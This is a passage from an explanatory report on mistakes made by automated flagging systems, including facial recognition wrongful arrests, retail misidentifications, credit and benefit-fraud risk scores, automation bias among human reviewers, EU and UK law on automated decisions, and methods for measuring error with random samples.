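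The lawsuit alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, then missed several more checks before Lipps was arrested. It says that her face, build and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the surveillance footage, that no witness from the banks had identified her, and that her financial records would have placed her in Tennessee. It also alleges that Heck presented the match as an identification without explaining that it was only a lead. Heck and the city deny both that he did this and that he failed to investigate further, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

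Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, although court records suggest that part of this time was also for unrelated probation violations. After her transfer to North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records that supported her account, and the authorities dropped the charges. A detective could have looked for this kind of evidence before seeking the warrant. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve and says she had by then lost her home, her car and her belongings.

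Many police forces already forbid officers from relying exclusively on a facial recognition result. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that, according to the complaint, West Fargo and state policies contain this rule. Fargo itself had no written policy and gave no in-house training. It has since adopted a policy, and its interim chief told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete".

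Wrongful arrests show that such rules sometimes fail, but nobody knows how often, because no one has counted the matches that officers checked properly and dropped. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in cities including Detroit, Reno, Phoenix, New York and Orlando. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known cases, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, and says that officers often fail to take further steps to verify the match. The true number may be higher, since an ACLU lawyer says that police in some cases deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. A stronger rule would require every warrant application to disclose the match, attach the picture searched and list the evidence that does not depend on the match, so that a judge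 could see if there was none.

In British shops, staff may act on a lead within minutes. Several chains use Facewatch, a system that compares shoppers' faces with a list of suspected offenders and alerts staff to a match. The mistakes happen at different points:

- Donaldson (2026), in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*, describes how staff made 67-year-old Ian Clayton leave a Home Bargains in Chester after the system wrongly linked him to a theft.
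- Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London removed Warren Rajah, whom they had confused with a flagged offender. According to Digital Watch's *Sainsbury’s ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification*, Facewatch had no alert or record about him at all.
- At another Sainsbury's, in August 2026, staff ejected Matt Arnold at the self-checkout although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. The company blamed employees for mishandling a valid alert, Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports, and suspended the system at that store.

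Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate and has sent more than 50,000 alerts, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). If the percentage refers to alerts, about 10 in every 50,000 are wrong. If it refers to faces scanned, a million scans would produce about 200 errors, and the share of alerts that were wrong would depend on how many of the scans were of offenders. Rajah would not be among the errors in either case, because the software never flagged him.

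Sainsbury's says a trained manager must review every potential match, but this rule did not protect Arnold. An alert could better prevent such mistakes if it showed the live image beside the stored one, with the time and the camera's location, and included an instruction for the manager to compare them before anyone approached a customer. Staff also need a way to correct a mistake on the spot. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that the staff who ejected Arnold told him to contact Facewatch, even though Sainsbury's later accepted that its own employees were at fault.

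### Passing a flag to someone else

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people could sue over a false alert only if it had been disclosed to a third party. TransUnion, a large credit-reporting company, sold businesses a product that warned them when a customer's name resembled one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US companies may not deal. For a time, the software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2021).

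Sergio Ramirez tried to finance a car in 2011, and the dealer received an alert about him. He said he lost the loan because of the alert, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday. He sued on behalf of more than 8,000 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million.

The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only some of the people affected by TransUnion's careless matching could sue. Howe reports in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue, but the other 6,332 could not. Federal courts hear only claims of concrete harm, so the majority looked for a similar traditional wrong and chose defamation, which requires someone to communicate the damaging statement to another person. The majority compared an alert that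 never left TransUnion's files to a defamatory letter in a desk drawer. The risk of TransUnion sending the alert was not enough, particularly as there was no evidence that most of these 6,332 people knew about it.

TransUnion also argued that its alerts were not technically false because they called each person only a "potential match". According to Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021), the Court rejected this because a misleading statement was close enough to a false one. Careful wording therefore has limits. "Potential match" was literally true of everyone who shared a name with someone on the list, but a car dealer could not know how little information the software had compared. "Selected for review" could also mislead if Reed's agency sent it to her landlord. Comparing dates of birth before issuing an alert would have helped far more than more cautious wording.

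Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given every consumer a personal right to accurate procedures and that violating such a right had long been enough to justify a lawsuit. The majority's rule determines who may claim damages in federal court, and an agency should not take it to mean that undisclosed flags are harmless. A credit bureau generally harms people by telling someone else about them, but a benefit agency can stop Reed's payments itself without sharing the flag with anyone outside the agency.

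### The case for publishing

A case in psychology tested the strictest rule, a ban on publication. Statcheck is a program that reads the statistical tests in a paper and recalculates their p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a researcher at Tilburg University, ran it on more than 50,000 papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. The reports appeared beneath papers by named authors, even when the program had found nothing wrong. They included a warning that the results were not definitive and needed checking by hand.

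An earlier study by Michèle Nuijten, one of the program's creators, and her colleagues had found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of psychology papers. In about one in eight, an inconsistency might have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Some apparent errors were legitimate, though, such as when researchers had adjusted their p-values because they ran many tests. The developers later put the program's accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. But if the program wrongly flagged 4% of correct results, and its mistakes were independent, a paper with 14 correct results would have a 44% chance of at least one false flag.

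The German Psychological Society objected that authors had no chance to respond before the reports appeared, and that a mistaken comment was hard to remove. Defenders of openness replied that the papers are already public, that other researchers rely on their numbers, and that anyone can repeat the calculation. Authors could also answer on the same page.

The defence is persuasive for statcheck because any reader can check the arithmetic it flags. It would have been fairer still to send each report to the authors a few weeks before posting it, and to publish their reply alongside. The defence does not work for an agency that wants to publish a list of high-risk claimants, because outsiders cannot inspect Reed's tenancy agreement or rerun the model. Neighbours who saw her name on the list could not find out that most people on it had done nothing wrong.

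## Keeping the human reviewer independent of the score

Even a well-worded notice shows the reviewer that the model picked the claim. If that knowledge sways the reviewer, the agency counts the model's score twice instead of getting a separate judgement of the evidence.

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers are right about 90% of claims when they judge for themselves. Among the 5,000 flagged claims, they would find against 270 of the 300 wrong ones and, by mistake, 470 of the 4,700 correct ones. If they simply followed the flag in a fifth of cases, they would catch six more wrong claims but find against 1,316 correct ones instead of 470. The share of adverse findings that are right would fall from 36% to 17%. Even the independent reviewers would usually be mistaken when they found against someone, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. The agency therefore needs reviewers who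 are independent and right far more than 90% of the time.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output too much weight. A reviewer may act on a mistaken flag despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system raised no flag. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, and it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the model. Someone who has just seen 87/100 beside Dana Reed's name may see a missing tenancy agreement as concealment when they would otherwise have assumed a delay in the post.

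Following a score can be reasonable, since some scores are more accurate than the people reading them, but people may also follow a score when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

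One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task. The experiment was small, but it suggests that deciding first makes people more independent without necessarily making them more accurate.

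The value of keeping reviewers independent depends on whether the reviewer or the model is usually right when they disagree. The agency's independent reviewers would clear 4,260 of the 5,000 flagged claims, and only 30 of those decisions would be wrong, so a reviewer who disagrees with the flag should nearly always keep to their own judgment. With the 95% precise model, which flagged 1,000 claims, the same reviewers would clear 140 and be wrong about 95 of them, so a reviewer who disagrees with that model has good reason to check the claim again.

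### Two studies of child-protection teams

Two studies from 2026 suggest that staff do not simply obey scores. Both concern American counties where small teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to take up. A model gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being removed from home within two years. It uses 460 facts, mostly about the family's past, and none from the new report.

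Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams had access to the score. It told those teams to make a first assessment, then open the score and take it into account, so the study is a real-world case of reviewers assessing a report before seeing its score.

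The scores rarely changed the teams' minds. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team, and caseworkers dismissed middling scores as useless. When a score clashed with their decision, they usually explained it away, for example by pointing out that the model gave too much weight to old events or could not take into account that a family already had a social worker. One team took no further action on a report that scored 19, because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already investigated them. The researchers found only two decisions that a score changed. The scores were 16 and 20, and both changes led to more scrutiny of the family.

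Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, but others rested on mistakes. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction, since a score ten points higher could have raised the odds of taking up a report by almost 80% or cut them by more than half. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

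Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large, unnamed county in the western United States. From December 2021, a technical limitation meant that teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. They report that seeing the score made teams less likely to take up low-risk reports, and more likely to send those they did take up to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. It reduced the share of reports rated "low" that teams took up by an estimated 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. The share changed little for high-risk reports and for those rated "very low". The "very low" result is odd if teams were using the score to weed out the safest cases. The effects faded over time, even as staff consulted the score more often.

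The comparison is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how mornings and afternoons each changed when the score arrived. The paper later acknowledges that this could not be done, because unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. Mornings may therefore always have been different. After the launch, morning teams took up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. The average risk score was the same in both sessions, but they received different kinds of reports. The person leading each meeting could also choose whether to consult the score.

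Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports with scores just below and just above the points where the label changes. Teams were more likely to take up a report, and to investigate it formally, when its score had just crossed from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), even though the predicted risk was almost the same. Teams seem to have anchored on the colour, but the result could be chance, because most of the other boundaries had no effect and crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly made teams less likely to take up a report.

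Neither study found staff who always followed the score. The staff discussed each case as a team, followed an established procedure and had a detailed account from a teacher, doctor or relative that was not part of the model's data. A reviewer working alone on a benefit claim, with little information beyond the data that produced the flag, may find it much harder to disagree with the flag.

Reviewers who resist a score do not necessarily judge well, either. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the scores would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. But officials decide on removals, so this partly measures how well the model predicts other officials' decisions. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that helped develop the Douglas County tool. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial that gives stronger evidence for showing scores. In that trial, Grimon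 and Mills (2025) found that giving child-protection staff a similar tool made their interventions more accurate and reduced injuries recorded by hospitals. An agency that hides a good score may therefore leave some people worse off.

### Ways to protect a reviewer's judgement

The simplest protection is to hide the score, as in the better notice about Reed's claim. This is easy to set up, but the reviewer loses any useful information the score contained. Reviewers assigned to a queue of flagged claims also still know that the model picked every one.

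The agency can also hide the flag by adding randomly chosen claims to the queue and leaving them unmarked. Reviewers should know that the queue contains such claims, but not which ones they are. If the agency added 1,000 random claims to its 5,000 flagged ones, about 20 of the added claims would be wrong, compared with about 60 if it added 1,000 more flagged claims of the same quality. It would therefore miss about 40 errors and burden about 980 people whose claims were correct. The flag would also be poorly hidden, since a reviewer who assumed every claim was flagged would be right five times out of six. Equal numbers of random and flagged claims would hide it better but would require 5,000 extra checks. The agency can also use the random claims to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

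The system can withhold the score until the reviewer has examined the evidence and locked in a provisional conclusion with a reason. After seeing the score, the reviewer can change the conclusion but has to explain why. The agency can later count how often reviewers switched towards the flag and, in cases where it learns the truth, how often the switch was right. If the extra entry takes two minutes, it will add about 167 hours of work over 5,000 cases. Busy reviewers may enter a meaningless first answer to reach the score, and conscientious ones may defend their first answer too stubbornly, as the Douglas County teams sometimes seem to have done.

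A second blind reader sees neither the score nor the first reader's conclusion. The agency needs a second reading only when the first reader proposes an adverse decision. In the example, that means 740 files, or 15% more reading. If the second reader is also right 90% of the time and the two readers' mistakes are independent, only 47 people with correct claims would face an adverse finding, but the agency would miss 27 more wrong claims.

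| How the 5,000 flags are reviewed | Wrong claims found | Correct claims found against | Adverse findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent reviewer | 270 | 470 | 36% |
| One reviewer who follows the flag in a fifth of cases | 276 | 1,316 | 17% |
| Two independent readers who must agree | 243 | 47 | 84% |
| Two readers, with half of the first reader's mistaken findings due to misleading records | 243 | 259 | 48% |

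The last row is probably more realistic. A second reader of the Belfast parent's file would also see a recorded departure and no recorded return, and could easily make the same mistake. Blind reading protects against one person's haste or deference, but only new evidence can correct a misleading record.

None of these designs will help a reviewer who has no time to read the file or is afraid to disagree. Reviewing the 5,000 files would take 833 hours at ten minutes each, or 2,500 hours at half an hour each. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK regulator, the ICO, advised that reviewers need the authority to override a system and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it.

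It also treated routine agreement as a warning sign, but an agency can only interpret the agreement rate if it knows the model's precision. The agency's independent reviewers would agree with 15% of flags from the model with 6% precision and 86% of flags from the model with 95% precision, so an 86% agreement rate would be alarming only for the first model.

Paperwork can also push reviewers to agree with the score. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume every high-risk report deserves a response unless the team gives reasons for overriding the presumption. That might be sensible where missing a child in danger is the worst mistake. In a benefit agency, it would make agreeing with the flag the quickest way to finish a case. Requiring equally full reasons for agreement and disagreement would remove that incentive, though reviewers would have to write more.

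### When the law treats a decision as made by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21).

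Schufa is a German credit bureau that sells lenders scores estimating whether people will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from Schufa, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. Schufa explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

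The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score under these rules, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the formula. The ruling means that a company supplying scores can be responsible for a decision that another organisation's staff announce. It does not specify how much reliance on a score is too much, so an organisation that uses one needs evidence of how often its staff depart from it and why.

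In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, the online platform mentioned earlier, €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without human assessment between 2018 and 2022. The case therefore doesn't raise the question of whether a human reviewer relied too heavily on an automated result. Deactivations for suspected fraud were temporary, but some for low ratings were permanent, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the maximum was 4%.

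Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 in Europe it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out fraud suspensions and other years. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* reports that Uber has appealed. The authority says that Uber has since stopped the practice.

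The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a person should have looked at these suspensions first, so a chance to dispute them afterwards would not have satisfied the authority. A driver suspended by mistake loses income until someone responds. PPC Land notes that the authority also argued, in a 2025 draft, that human assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. EU law may change, however. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and stating that organisations may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

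Since 5 February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), in the amended Data Protection Act, requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The UK GDPR has matching provisions for other organisations. If a decision is solely automated and significant, these organisations must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out.

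Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support. An employer that believes its staff make the decisions will probably not offer applicants the safeguards for solely automated ones.

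The ICO's detailed guidance on the new test was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The regulator published the draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the final version was due that summer, and a statutory code of practice was not expected to take effect until 2027. But on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. *AdTech 3.0* also notes that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026).

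Organisations therefore have to apply the test without final guidance. A policy stating that a person makes every decision proves little. An organisation would have much better evidence that reviewers had judged the cases for themselves if it locked in their first views before showing them the score, and recorded the time they spent on each file and any overrides.

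## Measuring error with a random sample

Even if its reviewers are independent, the invented agency will not learn of the 1,700 wrong claims its model missed unless it also checks some claims that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Selective labels

Suppose the agency investigates all 5,000 flagged claims, finds the 300 wrong ones and assumes that the other 95,000 are correct. It would calculate a base rate of 0.3%, a recall of 100% and a lift of 20 from its records. The true figures are 2%, 15% and 3. Selective labels make a mediocre model look excellent because staff check only the claims it flagged.

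Retraining the model on those records makes the problem worse, because they list 1,700 wrong claims as correct. If many of these involve undeclared self-employed work, the new version will treat self-employment as a sign that a claim is correct and flag fewer such claims, so the next year's records will contain even less evidence of the problem. Leaving unflagged claims out of the training data would not help much, because the model would then learn only from the kinds of claim that earlier versions flagged.

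The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trained its model for Universal Credit advances on older claims that a fraud investigator had judged, according to its heavily redacted *DWP Data Protection Impact Assessment*. Investigators usually look at claims that somebody already suspects. The department listed mistakes and social biases in this historical data as a risk, and relied on testing to reduce them.

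Checking only the cases a model flags can be reassuring even when the model misses most of what it is looking for. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of the postings it flagged would have found few mistakes. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught, because better-paid jobs tended to have long postings that mentioned remote work only once.

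The remedy is a control group of claims that the agency selects at random and checks as thoroughly as the flagged ones. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly pointed out that DWP's targeted reviews of Universal Credit were finding errors in about 30% of claims, the same share as its random sampling (a lift of 1), according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. A DWP official replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate and that the project was still at an early stage.

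An agency may want to reuse its old investigations. In *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021) propose a way to choose which cases to add to an old set and which to drop. They aim for a sample in which, among people with the same background characteristics, the chance of being checked does not depend on the contents of the unreliable record. The method assumes that nothing else connected with the truth about a case influenced whether it was originally chosen. If investigators followed tip-offs or hunches without recording them, that assumption would fail, and rebalancing the sample could not fix the problem.

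### The estimate and its margin of error

If an agency draws *n* claims by lot and finds *x* wrong, its estimate of the error rate is *p* = *x*/*n*. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the agency repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many checks.

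The invented agency should sample flagged and unflagged claims separately to learn both how often flags are right and how much they miss. Suppose it fully checks 500 flagged claims and 1,000 unflagged ones, and finds about as many errors as expected from the true rates.

| | Claims | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated error rate | Claims each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 30 | 6% ± 2 points | 10 |
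| Unflagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% ± 0.8 points | 95 |

A single random sample of 1,500 from all 100,000 claims would have included only about 75 flagged claims, so the margin of error on precision would have been more than 5 percentage points.

The agency has to weight each checked claim by one divided by its chance of selection, because flagged claims make up a third of the sample but only 5% of all claims. A flagged claim had a 1 in 10 chance and counts as 10 claims, while an unflagged one had a 1 in 95 chance and counts as 95. The checks found 30 errors among flagged claims and 18 among unflagged ones, so the estimated number of wrong claims is 30 × 10 + 18 × 95 = 2,010, or 2% of the total. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 48 errors in 1,500 checks, or 3.2%, which overestimates the error rate. The same method works for any random sample in which every claim had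 a known chance of selection greater than zero, including a sample of finished decisions.

To get the margin for the whole pool, the agency multiplies each group's variance, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, by the square of that group's share of all claims, adds the results and takes the square root:

1.96 × √(0.05² × 0.06 × 0.94/500 + 0.95² × 0.018 × 0.982/1,000) ≈ 0.8 points

The base rate is thus somewhere between about 1.2% and 2.8%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged claims, and it also makes the model's lift and recall uncertain. The lift is about 3 but could plausibly be from 2 to 5, and the recall is about 15% but could be from 11% to 24%. A claim that a model is "three times better than chance" therefore means little without the sample size.

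The formula fails when the agency finds no errors. If it checked 1,000 unflagged claims and all were correct, the margin would be zero, as though the agency had proved that the other 94,000 were correct too. The rule of three instead sets an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, where *n* is the number of claims checked. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 checks with no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, which still allows for 285 wrong claims among the 95,000. After 100 such checks, the limit is 3%, or 2,850 wrong claims, so a small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the model misses nothing.

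### Comparing groups of people

Agencies also need to know whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and this takes much larger samples. To compare error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of checks needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

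| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Checks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 6% | 3% | 750 |
| 6% | 5% | 8,200 |
| 1.8% | 3.6% | 1,300 |
| 1.8% | 2.3% | 12,600 |

The agency could find out whether its flags are right half as often for one group as for another, but detecting a difference between 6% and 5% would take more flagged claims than it has. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute only about 50 people to a random sample of 1,000, so the agency would have to draw extra claims from that group and weight the results. It would also have to know who belongs to the group.

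### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, which claimants have to repay. It compares the requests for advances that its model rates high risk with a control group, which combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". One important strength of this design is that staff receive a mixture of high-risk and control requests, with no risk rating and no indication that the model sent them, so they should judge both kinds in the same way. In 2024–25, the share of requests that staff found fraudulent was 2.9 times as high in the high-risk group as in the control group, which DWP rounds to three.

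If half the control group came from each category and DWP simply pooled the results, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the control group at least half the high-risk rate. The invented agency would get 6% divided by 3.9%, or about 1.5, when the true lift is 3. DWP reported 2.9, so presumably either it weighted the results or "equal proportions" means that it sampled the same fraction of each category. It published no sample size or margin of error, so readers cannot tell how precise the figure is.

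In July 2025 DWP also published an analysis, with figures, of how the model treats different groups. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier version from February 2024 had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly. In the table of the 2025 figures, 1 means the same chance as the comparison group, which is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows and UK nationals for the last row.

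| Group | Chance that the model flags a request | Chance that staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model's clearest fault was with people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet staff were 42% less likely to refuse the requests it flagged. DWP acknowledged that the model was working less well than it expected for the older groups and promised to retrain it. The figure of 49 for people over 65 is much less certain because they made up only 0.1% of the data.

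The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. Flags led to refusal about as often for them as for UK nationals, so the flags were about equally well founded. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, they were more than twice as likely to have a request checked and then approved. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, says, based on classified information from DWP, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The disparity could still arise, because a model can use other facts that differ between nationalities.

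The new figures seem to weaken some criticism of the model. In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the legal charity Public Law Project counted disabled people among those the model discriminated against. In 2024–25, however, the model flagged people who had reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as people who had not, although a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

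DWP treats a difference in flagging as a good sign if the chance of refusal differs in the same direction, arguing that this suggests the model flags each group in line with how common fraud is in that group. The inference is unsound. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, 200 of them fraudulent. The model flags 500 requests from group A, 50 of them fraudulent, and 250 from group B, 20 of them fraudulent. Group A's requests are twice as likely to be flagged, and its flags are right more often (10% against 8%), so the model passes DWP's test. Yet fraud is equally common in both groups, and the model catches a quarter of it in group A but a tenth in group B. DWP could discover this only by checking unflagged requests from each group.

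Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could analyse. DWP uses its optional equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of those flagged had done so. Amnesty International, quoted in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), argued that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. A random sample can partly solve this problem because following up a few thousand people for their answers is much easier than following up 1.4 million, though people should remain free to refuse.

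#### How much fraud the model stops

The 2.9 figure measures how efficiently the model finds fraud, not how much fraud it finds. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's then top official, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years. Staff had rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model flagged, so it saved no more than about £700 per rejected request. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, puts the savings at £4.4 million since May 2022.

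Schofield also told MPs that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. The department infers the amount of fraud from its wider fraud statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 was between £0 and £60 million. The model saves roughly £1.5 million a year, so it could be stopping anywhere from about 2% to all of the fraud that other controls miss, depending on how much still gets through.

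DWP uses random sampling to measure error in most other benefit spending. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the benefits measured this way in 2025–26 accounted for 91% of expenditure. DWP estimated that 8.5% of Universal Credit spending was overpaid, down from 9.7% a year earlier. The lack of a rate for advances is odd, because DWP already checks randomly chosen low-risk requests for its control group, and those results, properly weighted, would yield a rate. Perhaps the sample is too small, or the checks are not thorough enough to measure error.

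DWP says its controls on advances, including the model, have more than halved the problem. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected cases over 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million, or £67 million to £100 million a year. The whole 2024–25 range is below that, so fraud has probably fallen. But DWP's estimate for 2021–22, £20 million to £85 million, overlaps heavily with the latest one, and neither shows how much of the fall is due to the model. Schofield credited the wider controls with preventing far more fraud than the model stopped directly.

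Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Trendall calculates that the rejected requests are less than 0.2% of all applications, and DWP did not say whether it has saved more than it has spent on the model. In reply, DWP cited the threefold figure and noted that staff make the final decisions. The National Audit Office agreed with the critics that the model over-referred older people and non-UK nationals, who were therefore more likely to have to find extra evidence. But it recommended that DWP build on its use of data analytics.

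The critics' point about proportionality is fair, though low savings alone do not prove that the model is useless. It might deter fraudsters, or there may be little fraud left to find. Figures for the base rate of fraud and the model's running costs would do much to settle the question. The minister's October 2026 answer, published by UK Parliament, did not give the outcomes by protected characteristic that the MP had asked for. DWP has sent MPs a newer assessment of the advances model's effectiveness, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

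### Audits that can stop early

Random checks take staff time and burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, so an agency should do no more of them than it needs. It might want to look at the results every week and stop once they are clear. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each extra look is another chance to be misled. If the true error rate is 2% and the agency looks ten times at evenly spaced points, it has about a 19% chance of getting a 95% interval that wrongly excludes 2% at least once, compared with 5% for a single look.

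Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. For every possible error rate *m*, two imaginary gamblers each start with £1. One bets that the true rate is higher than *m* and the other that it is lower. After each check, the auditor calculates a new estimate *Z* of the overall rate, weighting the result according to the claim's chance of selection. The auditor then multiplies the first gambler's money by 1 + λ(*Z* − *m*) and the second's by 1 − λ(*Z* − *m*), where λ is a stake fixed before the check.

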